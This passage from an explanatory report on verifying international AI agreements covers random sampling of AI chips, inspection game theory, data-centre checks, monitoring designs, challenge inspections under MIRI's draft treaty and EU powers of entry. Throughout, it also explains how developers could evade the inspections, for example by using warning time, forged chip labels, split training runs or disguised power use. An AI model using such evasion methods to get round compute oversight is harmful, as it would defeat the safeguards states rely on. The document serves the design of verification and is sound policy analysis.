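The formula slightly understates the chance of detection because an inspector wouldn't check the same chip twice. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) gives the exact version. If m of N chips are missing, the chance is

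1 − C(N − m, n) ÷ C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For 3,000 checks and 100 missing chips out of 100,000, this raises the answer only from 95.0% to 95.3%.

The number of checks needed depends on the fraction of chips missing, so 300 checks are enough to detect a 1% gap in any large fleet. But 1,000 hidden chips are equally useful to a violator whether they came from a fleet of 100,000 or a million, and detecting them in the larger fleet takes ten times as many checks. The verifier therefore has to decide how many missing chips matter. The IAEA sets thresholds of this kind for nuclear material, called significant quantities, such as 8 kg of plutonium.

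Sampling is much worse at finding small changes than large ones. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* gives the example of someone altering 100 of the about 27 million pieces in a model file. A checker would need to examine roughly 810,000 pieces for a 95% chance of finding an altered one. A large training run is easier to detect because it occupies thousands of chips.

### What could defeat the sample

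The formula assumes a random draw. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) pointed out that a violator may tamper with the population from which inspectors draw. A developer could leave chips off its declaration, for example, so the verifier should also take serial numbers from manufacturers' sales records. The developer could also claim that missing chips broke and were scrapped. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* rules out this excuse by counting broken chips as working until an international body certifies their destruction.

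The formula also assumes that nobody replaces missing chips during the visit. If 1% of chips are missing, a sample of 300 includes about three of them on average. A developer that saw the list an hour early could borrow three chips from elsewhere and pass. The inspector should therefore reveal the serial numbers only after she arrives and stop staff from moving hardware until she has finished. Serial numbers also make it harder to substitute a different chip, if they are hard to forge.

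Finally, the check itself must be reliable. If d is the chance that an inspector recognises a problem with a chip she has selected, the formula becomes

1 − (1 − f × d)^n.

If a check catches a missing chip only half the time (d = 50%), the chance of detection with 1% of chips missing and 300 checks falls from 95% to 78%. According to NEI Magazine, nuclear inspectors count items to find missing ones, and use weighing and radiation measurements to find items from which someone has removed part of the material. These measurements are typically accurate to within 1–10%, and smaller discrepancies require laboratory analysis. Similarly, inspectors at a data centre could easily see an empty slot but would need to look more closely to spot a dummy chip.

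A more rigorous check can't make up for a sample that is too small. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a method for proving that an AI model computed its answers as claimed. The method checks three of 161 pieces of the computation, so if only one piece is false, the chance of selecting it is 1.9%.

### Notice and the time needed to hide evidence

A surprise visit works if the developer gets less warning than it needs to remove or alter the evidence. Suppose a hall holds 9,000 declared chips and 1,000 undeclared ones, and staff can remove 20 undeclared chips an hour. An inspector compares 30 randomly chosen chips with the register.

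| Warning | Undeclared chips left | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 96% |
| 12 hours | 760 | 91% |
| 48 hours | 40 | 12% |

Twelve hours of warning barely helps the developer here, but two days is enough to defeat the inspection in most cases. The warning period starts when the developer first suspects a visit, for example because of a leak or a visa application.

Heavy equipment such as cooling systems may take days or weeks to remove, but a developer can alter computer records in minutes, so even an unannounced inspector may arrive too late. Records therefore need an arrangement like the electronic mailbox at nuclear fuel plants. The developer could regularly send the verifier a hash of each record, a short digital fingerprint that will no longer match if anyone alters the record. The hash keeps the contents secret, but it doesn't prove that the record was true when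 the developer made it.

Surprise checks can also work on individual chips. Baker and colleagues suggest querying chips at random times to confirm that they are still running the required monitoring software. Each chip would have to answer almost at once, so an operator who had removed the software would have no time to reinstall it.

### Random visits and fixed schedules

Suppose that a violation lasts three months and leaves no evidence afterwards. If the verifier makes k visits on independently chosen random days of the year, each has a one-in-four chance of falling during the violation. The chance that at least one does is

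1 − (3/4)^k.

Four randomly timed visits a year give a 68% chance of catching a violation that lasts three months, and it takes 11 to exceed 95%. If the verifier instead visits on the first day of each quarter and the developer knows this, the developer can start the violation on 2 January and finish on 31 March, so the same four visits have no chance of catching it.

Inspections on one random day in each quarter are still partly predictable. If the inspector comes on 10 January, the developer knows it won't be inspected again until April. Choosing dates independently at random avoids this because a visit today does not change the chance of another next week.

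The 68% also assumes that every visit during the violation exposes it. If the inspector's sample has only a 26% chance of finding the gap, the chance of detection over four visits falls to 24%. But if evidence survives for three months after the violation ends, the window for finding it doubles to half the year, and four fully reliable visits have a 94% chance of detecting it, though some of these detections come after the violation is over.

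*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through a similar case, in which an auditor examines eight of a company's 20 data controls each year and recognises 80% of the deficiencies in them. The chance of catching a particular deficiency is 8/20 × 0.8 = 32% in one audit and 69% over three. The book concludes that improving auditors' accuracy or choice of targets matters more than hiring more auditors. That depends on what each option costs, because perfect accuracy would raise the annual chance only to 40%, whereas examining all 20 controls would raise it to 80%.

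How soon the verifier must detect a violation depends on what the violator could do next. The IAEA estimates the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn diverted material into metal parts for a bomb:

- 7–10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal;
- 1–3 weeks for pure compounds of these materials;
- 1–3 months if they are in used reactor fuel;
- 3–12 months for uranium enriched to less than 20%.

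Material that a state could convert quickly needs more frequent checks. The IAEA may accept slower detection in a state where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities, according to a glossary passage quoted in NPEC's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*.

The IAEA has separate inspection goals for timeliness and for the quantity of material, and FDD (2017) reports that in practice the agency puts more weight on quantity. An AI verifier would probably need to put more weight on timeliness for large training runs, because the developer can copy the model as soon as the run is finished.

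### Why the inspector randomises

A verifier with a fixed number of visits can also use them up too early. If it has made all four by September, the developer can safely start a three-month violation in October. Dresher studied this problem in 1962 using game theory, which analyses choices that depend on what an opponent will do. According to *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013), such inspection games began with work on arms reduction treaties and later spread to tax inspection and auditing.

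Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, solves a general version of Dresher's game. In a simple case, the verifier has one visit to use in two months, and the developer needs one month for a violation. The developer gains 1 if it gets away with the violation, loses 1 if an inspector catches it and gets 0 if it complies throughout. The verifier's payoffs are the reverse, and its choices in the first month lead to these results:

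| | Developer complies at first | Developer violates at once |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier visits | −1 | 1 |
| Verifier waits | 0 | −1 |

If the verifier visits in the first month and finds the developer complying, it gets −1, because it has no visit left and the developer can safely violate in the second month. If the verifier waits and the developer complies, it gets 0, because the verifier is certain to visit in the second month and the developer will keep complying.

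A predictable verifier always loses. If it always visits in the first month, the developer waits, and if it always waits, the developer violates at once. Now let x be the chance of a visit in the first month. The verifier's expected payoff is −x against a developer that complies at first and x − (1 − x) = 2x − 1 against one that violates at once. The verifier does best by making the two equal, so that the developer gains nothing by guessing:

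−x = 2x − 1, so x = 1/3.

The verifier's expected payoff rises from −1 to −1/3. By the same reasoning, the developer has a one-in-three chance of violating in the first month. On average, out of nine such games, the developer complies throughout in four, violates undetected in four and is caught in one.

Randomising therefore helps a lot but doesn't eliminate violations, because one visit can't cover two months. Raising the penalty for being caught from 1 to 10 also helps, cutting the chance that the developer violates at all from 56% to 16%. In von Stengel's general solution, with four visits in 12 months, the developer's expected gain is 0.42 if the penalty is 1 and about 0.01 if it is 10.

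The verifier can do better still by publicly committing to the random schedule, announcing the probability of a visit but keeping the date secret. Von Stengel shows that the developer then complies as long as any visits remain. In the two-month game, the chance of a violation falls from 56% to 33%, and violations occur only after the verifier has used its visit. This is a good reason to avoid a published annual quota, or at least to let the verifier exceed it.

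### When visits are costly

*Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the ideal inspection scheme as one that induces legal behaviour. The cost of visits can prevent this. Suppose that a visit costs the verifier $10 million and always exposes a violation if there is one, and that exposing a violation is worth $1 billion to the verifier. A visit is then worthwhile only if the chance of a violation is at least 1%. If developers violated less often than this, a verifier that counted only its own costs would stop visiting, and violations would become attractive again. This example assumes that neither side sees the other's choice in advance, as does the model of unannounced audits of AI companies in *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026).

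Higher fines save the verifier money on visits but don't reduce violations. In the earlier example, concealment was worth $10 billion and the fine was $50 billion, so the developer is indifferent between violating and complying if the chance of a visit is 20%. Doubling the fine to $100 billion lets the verifier cut this chance to 10%, but the violation rate stays at 1%, because at that rate visits are just worth their cost.

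*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) summarises laboratory experiments in which higher penalties reduced inspections, as the theory predicts, but offenders responded to the penalties more than it predicts. Higher fines may therefore still deter violations. A law requiring a minimum number of visits would also help, because the verifier couldn't go below that number when violations became rare.

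### The cost of false alarms

Random sampling can produce false alarms surprisingly often. If an inspector checks 300 chips at a data centre where none is missing, and each check has a 1% chance of wrongly reporting a problem, the chance of at least one false alarm is 95%. That is the same as the chance of finding a gap when 1% of chips are missing and every check is perfect. If she independently repeats each check that raises an alarm, the chance that any chip at an innocent developer's site fails both checks is about 3%. The repeat has to use a different method if the false alarm has a lasting cause, such as a damaged label.

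Measurements involve a choice of threshold. Suppose that the hours left unexplained at an honest data centre vary around zero with a standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) of 2 million chip-hours a month. A developer secretly uses 6 million. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, the verifier faces this choice:

| Alarm threshold | False alarm in a month | At least one in a year | Chance of detecting the hidden use in a month |
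|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million chip-hours | 2.3% | 24% | 84% |
| 6 million chip-hours | 0.1% | 2% | 50% |

The lower threshold catches more violations but disrupts almost a quarter of honest sites each year. It would be the better choice if an alarm led only to a quick second check, but not if an alarm shut down the data centre. The IAEA generally sets the false-alarm probability of its tests low, for instance at 1%, to limit how many discrepancies it has to investigate.

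The violator can also respond to the threshold, for example by using only 3 million hours a month for twice as long. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) therefore extends ordinary statistical testing to inspections in which an opponent may manipulate the data. Taking more measurements can help against such an opponent. In simulations from *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), one method of disguising a training run usually hid it from a five-minute reading of power use but rarely hid it for a whole day.

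### Random sampling of AI chips since 2023

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes random sampling of AI chips. Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022. Each chip would save a hash of the model weights in its memory at random moments, on average once every ten days. Inspectors would pick chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, look for tampering and read the hashes. The developer would then have to show which training run had produced those weights.

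Consider a run of about 10^25 FLOP, completed in 30 days by a developer with 100,000 H100 chips. At peak speed it would occupy about 3,800 chips, or 3.8% of the total. Each has a 95% chance of saving at least one hash during the month, so a random check has about a 3.6% chance of finding evidence. Some 63 checks a month give a 90% chance of detection. Shavit calculates the number of checks needed each year for runs of different sizes:

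| Size of run | Developer with 100,000 chips | Pool of 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^23 FLOP (GPT-3) | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | 60 | 6,020 |

Several companies could each contribute a few chips to a secret run, so Shavit proposes sampling all developers' chips as if they belonged to one owner. For a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, he estimated that catching any run of 10^25 FLOP would take 232,000 checks a year. If each inspector made 1,000 checks a year, this would require 232 inspectors. The IAEA had 280 in 2021. With Epoch AI's more recent count of 20.2 million frontier chips, the number of inspectors would double to around 470 if the other assumptions held. Training at half of peak speed would roughly halve that number, because the run would occupy twice as many chips or last twice as long.

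A developer gains little by spreading a training run over more time. If it uses half as many chips for twice as long, each check is half as likely to find one of them, but inspectors make twice as many checks before the run finishes. Shavit finds that even making a run 100 times longer lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%. Using more chips for less time makes detection more likely.

The stated chance of detection applies only to runs at least twice the size of the legal threshold, because a hash saved before a run passes the threshold does not prove a violation. The proposal also depends on chips with trustworthy logging software, and Shavit acknowledged that many of the chips already sold lacked the necessary security features. He presented the proposal as a design with unsolved technical problems.

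Later work has kept random sampling but relied less on the chips' own logs. Baker estimated in 2023 that inspecting chips would cost about as much as states already accept for nuclear inspections, or less. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if they had access, while most other methods need years of research. They propose tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for secret data centres. The draft treaty takes a similar approach. Governments would have 120 days to list their large clusters and move them to declared sites, and would then have to announce any transfer of chips at least 14 days ahead. This would give inspectors an up-to-date list to sample from.

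Baker and colleagues, and Scher and Thiergart, also discuss sampling the computation itself by re-running parts of a declared training job to see whether the results match. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) calculates that if a developer has falsified 100 of 1,000 blocks of work, re-running ten random blocks gives a 65% chance of catching it. This avoids most of the computation needed to repeat the whole job, but it covers only work that the developer has declared. Inspectors still need to examine the chips and account for their computing time to find a job that is missing from the records.

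## What inspectors could check at an AI data centre

Suppose an operator declares a data centre with 10,000 H100 chips and says the chips only answer customers' queries. Inspectors could count the chips with little more than a list of serial numbers and access to the racks. Finding out what the chips have been computing is much harder and requires either new technology or a close look at the operator's secrets.

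Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often make up for technology that isn't ready. For example, cameras and guards can protect chips that lack built-in defences against tampering, and an inspector who reads the operator's code can do the job of a future tool that would check the code without revealing it. In 2024 they estimated how feasible various checks were and how long it would take to design and introduce them:

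| Check | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Count chips by serial number | High | Under 1 year |
| Monitor everything that enters or leaves the site | High | Under 2 years |
| Give chips an identity that is hard to forge | High | 1–3 years |
| Limit the network links between groups of chips | High | 1–2 years |
| Compare chip activity with a recorded pattern | High | Under 2 years |
| Have inspectors read the code | Medium | 1–2 years |
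| Re-run samples of declared work | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Build a data centre that both sides trust | Medium | 1–6 years |

"High" means Scher and Thiergart know of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means the check needs some innovation, which fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year. They have low confidence in most of these estimates. The estimates also assume that governments are as determined as the United States was after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Without that determination, even a chip count could take much longer to arrange.

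### Securing the site and its records

Inspectors should start with the computer records, because an engineer in another city could log in and delete them within seconds. To prevent this, some of the team could have the operator block its own staff's remote access without disconnecting customers, while others watch the exits.

The operator would then copy its logs to a drive that both sides seal. The most useful logs show which chips ran which job, how much power they drew and who entered the halls. The drive can stay in the building, because the inspectors can detect any later change if they take away a hash of its contents.

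This preserves the records as they were when the inspectors arrived. It cannot recover records the operator deleted earlier or show that the remaining ones are accurate. Inspectors can compare them with records the operator doesn't control, such as the electricity supplier's bills, but the bills show only how much power the site used.

### The building and its power supply

Inspectors can next compare the building with its declaration, checking whether the floor plan is complete, where the power cables lead and whether the cooling equipment suits the declared number of chips. A locked hall with its own cooling pipes would be an obvious reason to look further.

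Scher and Thiergart put the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip. The declared 10,000 chips should draw about 13 megawatts at full load. If the meters in the computing halls show 14.3 megawatts, the extra 1.3 megawatts could be powering 1,000 undeclared chips or a large number of ordinary servers, so the inspectors would have to find out what is using it.

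A reading of 13 megawatts wouldn't prove that the declaration is correct either. A site with 11,000 chips would draw the same amount if the operator ran them at 91% of full power on average. The comparison is even less reliable if a site mixes older and newer chips, or AI chips with other computers. For a similar reason, the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* calls for governments to avoid housing AI chips alongside unrelated hardware. According to its commentary, this may be too inconvenient because many data centres already mix the two.

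Inspectors can find large discrepancies quickly by checking power and cooling. If a building draws 30 megawatts but its operator has declared chips that need 13, inspectors know before opening a rack that something is missing from the declaration.

### Counting and identifying the chips

Under the draft treaty, governments would register the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips in every cluster larger than 16 H100s, and update the register at least every 90 days. Inspectors can check a random sample instead of every chip. If 1% of the chips don't match the register, checking about 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one that doesn't.

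Inspectors need to sample from both the chip register and the racks. If they pick serial numbers from the register and ask to see those chips, they can discover that some are missing, but not that the operator left others off the register. To find undeclared chips, they have to pick slots in the racks and check the chips there against the register. They should include storerooms and loading bays, because an operator can unplug undeclared chips and put them back after the visit.

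Scher and Thiergart warn that checking basic serial numbers would not stop a determined cheat, who could put the label of a missing chip on a cheap substitute. A better check uses a private key, a secret number stored inside the chip, which a substitute with a forged label would lack. The inspector sends the chip a random message, the chip signs it with its key, and the inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's records.

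Some chips, including the H100, already contain such a key, but Scher and Thiergart consider it unclear how well the chips protect it. Someone who extracted the key could make another device answer in the chip's place. Inspectors could make this harder by disconnecting the server from the network during the test, so that the answer has to come from inside the server.

A correct chip count shows that the declared chips are on site, so they can't be running in a secret data centre elsewhere. But inspectors can't tell from the count whether those chips spent the past month answering queries or training a prohibited model, because they would look identical either way. The count also can't reveal undeclared chips that the operator keeps at another address.

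### How the chips are connected

Inspectors could tell from the cables between chips what kind of work the chips could do together. Chips training a large model constantly exchange gradients, the corrections made to the model as it learns. This requires fast connections between thousands of chips. A finished model can answer text queries on a much smaller group of chips, which needs to send only text outside the group.

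Scher and Thiergart propose using this difference by dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips. The chips in a group would have fast links to each other but only slow links to the rest of the building. A data centre with 10,000 chips would have about 78 such groups. Inspectors could trace the cables and examine the network equipment without seeing any code, and cameras could show whether anyone changed the connections after they left.

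This check avoids a weakness of compute accounting, which is that a developer can use secretly efficient software to free chip-hours for undeclared work. Those hours are of little use for a large training run if slow links prevent the groups of chips from training together.

But a single group can still train a model by itself. At half of its peak speed, a group of 128 H100s performs

128 × 0.5 × 10^15 = 6.4 × 10^16 operations per second.

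At that rate it would need about five years to reach 10^25 FLOP but six months to reach 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the draft treaty. Groups of this size therefore suit the higher limit much better. A verifier enforcing the lower limit would need smaller groups or additional checks.

The limits would also interfere with lawful services. Images and video take up far more bandwidth than text, so an operator might have to stop generating them. Researchers are finding ways to train models over slower connections, so a limit that works today could become useless. The draft treaty would let its technical body limit bandwidth and revise its verification methods.

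### Whether the declared work is real

If the chips could have carried out a prohibited training run, inspectors have to examine what the chips ran, starting with the operator's register of jobs. A simple register might list the model, purpose and number of chips for each job, but an operator can easily invent such entries or list one large run as 20 small ones.

Inspectors could read the code that the chips are running. This needs little new technology, but it gives inspectors access to some of the operator's most valuable secrets. They would also have to confirm that the code they are shown is the code the chips are running. Even then, they would learn only what is running during the visit, so this check would miss a training run that finished the week before.

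Scher and Thiergart suggest using a short period of access to make later checks less intrusive. The operator runs an approved job while an inspector reads the code, and sensors record the job's pattern of power use and network traffic. Afterwards the inspector needs only the sensors, but she can ask to see the code again if the pattern changes.

An operator could try to make a prohibited job imitate the approved pattern. In Scher and Thiergart's illustration, training uses 40% of a chip's capacity and answering queries uses 20%. Slowing the training run to 20% would disguise it in this respect but double the time it takes, which a government might well accept. Imitating a specific job's recorded pattern in every measurement at once would be harder. Earlier studies have successfully classified computing jobs from such measurements, but nobody in them was trying to deceive the classifier.

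The sensor readings depend little on the subject of the work. A model answering questions about sport produces nearly the same pattern as one answering questions about cybersecurity, so the operator can demonstrate the job with harmless queries and keep the real ones secret. But the pattern also wouldn't reveal that someone was using a permitted model for a prohibited purpose.

A verifier can get stronger evidence about a declared training run by re-running a sample of it. The operator keeps copies of the model from different points in the run, together with the training data and settings. The verifier picks one copy, repeats the next stretch of training in a data centre that both sides trust, and checks whether the result matches the operator's next copy. This can confirm that the run took place, how large it was and what data it used. Small differences may have innocent causes, so both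 sides have to agree beforehand on how close a match must be.

A developer could still defeat this check by splitting a prohibited training run into several permitted ones, each continuing from the last. The verifier can prevent this by requiring every new model to start from random numbers that the verifier can reproduce. An honest developer that wanted to improve an existing model would then have to declare the earlier training too, so that the verifier could add it to the new training.

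The other trick is possible because chips often repeat operations during training to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a job that needs 10^25 operations but takes 1.5 × 10^25 with the repeats. An operator could claim to have repeated operations when it had used more memory instead. It could then use the other 5 × 10^24 operations, five times the draft treaty's limit, for undeclared work. To rule this out, the verifier has to know how the job used the chips as well as whether its result was correct.

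If doubts remain, the operator can shut the chips down. Inspectors can easily verify this by checking that the chips have no power or, as Scher and Thiergart suggest, by having staff remove them from the racks and stack them on a table. A shutdown would stop any further violation, but it would also halt every legitimate service that depends on the chips, so an operator would be unlikely to accept it for long without proof.

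### Monitoring between visits

Inspectors can learn much more from a visit if equipment has been recording the chips' activity since the last one. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. One of their schemes combines verification hardware in each data centre with a separate data centre that both sides have checked and that can analyse confidential information without revealing it.

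Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes a way to do this with existing chips. The design is a working draft from MIRI, the nonprofit behind the draft treaty, and works as follows:

1. Network taps copy the data that passes between the operator's machines.
2. The taps send the verifier signed hashes of this data, while the operator stores the data itself.
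3. The verifier later picks random records and asks the operator to produce them.
4. The operator feeds these records into an isolated computer system on the site, which checks that they match the hashes and repeats the computation.
5. The system gives the verifier an answer in a format that both sides agreed in advance.

Suppose the operator trained a prohibited model in March and inspectors arrive in May. The operator could show them false logs for March, unless taps had already given the verifier hashes of the data. In that case, the operator would have to produce the actual data behind those hashes. Refusing, or claiming to have lost the data, would itself be a finding.

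Inspectors would spend more time on the monitoring equipment and less on the chips. In Cankaya's plan, cameras, sensors or guards continuously monitor the perimeter, the people who enter, the devices they touch and the taps' cables. Inspectors occasionally check a random selection of the sensors and seals, and confirm who made each device. Neither side has to trust a chip made by the other, because each can build its own devices and compare their results.

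The equipment should cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For 10,000 H100s at $25,000 each, that means less than $25 million, and ideally less than $2.5 million. Cankaya wants a system that operators could install within weeks or months, whereas Harack and colleagues allow for five years. The timelines differ partly because Cankaya is setting a target for engineers, while Harack and colleagues are estimating when states could rely on verification.

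Constant monitoring also produces false alarms. A hash may fail to match because of cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that changed one bit in a chip's memory. If the verifier dismisses mismatches, cheaters can pass off their violations as faults, but if it treats every mismatch as cheating, the agreement will soon collapse. Cankaya calls for an agreed series of increasingly intrusive investigations that ends in a finding of either error or intent, but leaves the details to people with experience of weapons inspections.

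Because taps can't record anything at a data centre where nobody has installed them, Cankaya's system can rule out secret work only if the verifier knows about every data centre that matters. There could be many of these. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will be able to spread a training run over many small sites with little loss of efficiency, so verifiers would have to monitor small data centres as well as large ones.

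### Searching an undeclared site

Inspectors have a simpler task at an undeclared site. MIRI's draft treaty prohibits keeping more than 16 connected H100s, or their equivalent, outside a declared facility, whatever the chips are used for. Inspectors who find 1,000 chips in a warehouse don't need to read code or re-run work, but they do have the difficult task of getting permission to enter before the chips are gone.

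MIRI has published two versions of the treaty, one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* and the other on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where the clauses on inspections appear in If Anyone Builds It's *Article X*. Both provide for challenge inspections on the basis of credible information:

| | Paper | Website |
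|---|---|---|
| Approval by the Executive Council | Consensus | Majority |
| Time until access | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Limit per country | 20 a year | 20 a year |
| Who can change the limit | The council by consensus | The council by majority |
| Inspectors | People on lists of approved inspectors | Staff of the treaty's own agency |

In the paper's version, the council decides by consensus and starts with only the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection on its own territory. The veto would make it easier for both to sign the treaty, but it would weaken verification in the two countries where it matters most. To partly make up for this, both countries would receive all the information that the treaty's technical body collects and could run their own intelligence efforts. These could expose a hidden site but wouldn't get inspectors into it.

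Deciding by majority vote makes detection more likely only once the council has grown, because in a council of two a majority requires both votes. In a council of five, three members could approve an inspection over the accused country's objection. They could also use this power to harass a rival, and a country with two reliable allies on the council could still block every request. Inspections are harder to block under the Chemical Weapons Convention, where a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it.

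The accused country might also refuse entry after the council has approved the inspection. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, and that other states could presume the country is hiding a more serious one. A government would then gain less by refusing entry, although the other states would still have to decide how to respond.

The 24-hour deadline is much shorter than the roughly five days a state can take under the chemical convention. This favours the inspectors, especially because both drafts let officials watch the site in the meantime and search people and vehicles that leave. If staff could remove 20 chips an hour, they could take 480 out of the racks in 24 hours but would struggle to get them past the gate. However, officials can't watch or search until they reach the site. The paper suggests keeping declared clusters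 within 12 hours of an international airport, but a secret site could be farther away.

A day is also enough time to wipe the chips' memory and delete logs, so the deadline helps inspectors prove that undeclared chips exist but makes it hard to prove what they did. At a declared site, where the chips are legal and only their use is in question, inspectors would need to give less notice or get records from equipment that was already running.

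The annual limit of 20 inspections protects countries from constant disruption. Twenty is more than enough if the verifier has an informant who knows the address. If the informant knows only that the chips are in one of 50 similar warehouses, using all 20 inspections gives a 40% chance of finding the right one. A government planning to cheat could plant false tips to use up the limit early in the year, then avoid further inspections until January. The council could raise the limit, but under the consensus rule a cheating member could block the increase.

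Both drafts require the inspected country and the country that requested the inspection to approve the inspectors. This lets each side exclude people it suspects of spying or bias. The treaty's officials would keep lists of approved inspectors, which should prevent a government from using up the 24 hours by rejecting one name after another. The drafts don't specify who gives the second approval if the council acts on its own information rather than a country's request.

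### Keeping the operator's secrets

A company may have spent billions of dollars on a model whose weights can be copied onto a few hard drives. Inspectors who read its code could also learn training methods that are easy to remember and valuable to any competitor. Governments may worry even more than companies, and Scher and Thiergart expect that in some futures a state could guard its models as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. Harack and colleagues describe a general trade-off between transparency and security, because states believe the openness needed to prove compliance makes them less safe.

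Managed access, which lets a site shield unrelated secrets, solves much of this problem for the physical checks. The operator can cover screens, keep inspectors out of its offices and lend them cameras so that they bring no devices of their own. Inspectors can still count chips, read power meters and trace cables. Managed access fails when they need to find out what the chips computed, because they would have to examine the code and data that the operator wants to keep secret.

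Choosing inspectors jointly reduces the risk that one of them is a spy, but even an honest inspector will remember the secrets she has seen. Scher and Thiergart consider having inspectors live at the site for a period with limited contact with their home country. If AI is advancing quickly, the secrets they learn may be out of date within months or a couple of years. These living conditions would make it even harder to recruit inspectors, who could earn much more at AI companies. Cankaya suggests mixed teams whose members come from different backgrounds and watch each other.

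The draft treaty also allows different rules for sensitive sites, such as military and intelligence facilities. These sites could have more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors. Such exceptions would make the treaty more acceptable to governments, but a government that wanted to hide a prohibited project would put it at one of these sites. Scher and Thiergart therefore advise against locating AI data centres in military facilities.

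The most promising way to protect secrets during an inspection is to have equipment check the confidential records and report only the result. The isolated system in Cankaya's design could receive the records of a job and report whether the job was permitted. The records would never leave the building, even in encrypted form, and no inspector would need to read them.

Even dishonest equipment could leak very little through such verdicts. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information. If the verifier received a million answers a day, stealing a one-terabyte file of model weights this way would take

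8 × 10^12 bits ÷ 10^6 bits a day = 8 million days,

or about 22,000 years. A password or encryption key is a different matter, because a typical key has only 256 bits and could leak through 256 rigged answers. Cankaya would counter this by letting the operator repeat the calculations and check everything that leaves the system. The equipment could also leak data through radio signals or sound, so sensors would have to watch for those as well.

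This protection still exists largely as a design. Scher and Thiergart point out that the two sides would have to rule out hidden weaknesses in chips that passed through many companies in several countries, which could take years of joint work. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around both network taps and security features in chips until research has made substantial progress.

In 2025 Baker and colleagues wrote that the field still needed pilot programmes, which could be set up through routes such as voluntary commitments by companies or work with government AI safety institutes. They also want experts to attack the proposed systems. A useful trial could combine the two at a willing company's data centre. One team would hide 100 undeclared chips and a short training run, and another would have a day to find them without learning anything else about the company's models.

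## Legal powers to enter a developer's premises, and the measured effect of surprise visits

A company that volunteers for a trial can let inspectors in, but other developers can refuse unless inspectors have a legal right to enter. That right is of limited use if inspectors must announce the visit a week ahead. European officials can already make surprise visits to some AI companies, but not to check general-purpose models. American inspectors would normally need a warrant, and Congress would first have to give them rules to enforce.

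### Surprise visits under EU law

The EU's powers of entry come from its rules on product safety. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) covers market surveillance, the checks that national authorities make on products for sale. Each member state must let its authorities carry out unannounced inspections and enter any premises, land or vehicle that a company uses for its business. The authorities may start an investigation without waiting for a complaint. A member state can make them ask a court for approval first, but the inspection can still be a surprise if the court doesn't tell the company.

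The AI Act applies these powers to AI systems and adds one for real-world tests of high-risk systems. National authorities can inspect these tests without notice, on site or remotely, under the provision reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60*. A company testing hiring software on actual job applicants could therefore receive a surprise visit.

The Act treats a product and the model behind it separately. ChatGPT is an AI system, while the GPT model that produces its answers is a general-purpose model. This distinction decides whether officials may enter:

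| What officials want to check | Who may check it | Unannounced entry |
|---|---|---|
| Real-world tests of a high-risk system | National authorities | Yes |
| Most AI systems on sale | National authorities | Yes |
| A system built on the provider's own general-purpose model | AI Office | Yes, at premises in the EU |
| The general-purpose model itself | European Commission, through the AI Office | No |

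For the models, the Commission has to rely on requests. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) lists what the AI Office may do: ask for documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, demand changes, have a model withdrawn from the market, and fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Neither this list nor the European Commission's *Article 92*, the provision on evaluations, includes physical entry. Article 92 allows access through software interfaces, source code and other technical means. Each request must give reasons and set a deadline, so the developer always has some warning.

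Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators' access to a model may include its weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and everything the developer's employees can see. The European Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would show what the evaluators looked at, which preserves a little surprise because the developer can't see which question they are pursuing. But evaluators can examine only a model they already know about, and they couldn't use this access to search a building for 1,000 undeclared chips.

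Since 27 July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment to the European Union's AI Act, has made the AI Office solely responsible for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. To check these systems, the office's staff may enter the company's business premises in the EU, copy records, question employees and seal rooms. The office must notify the company when it opens a formal investigation, but staff can inspect before then, which helps preserve surprise. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* compared a draft of these powers to those in competition law, under which Commission officials have long raided companies suspected of fixing prices.

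Where national law requires a judge's approval, the judge may ask whether the planned measures are arbitrary or excessive, but not whether the inspection is necessary. If a company obstructs the inspectors, national authorities must help them, with the police if appropriate. The AI Office can also charge the company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses. A company with a turnover of €36.5 billion takes in €100 million a day, so a month of refusal could cost it

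30 × 5% × €100 million = €150 million.

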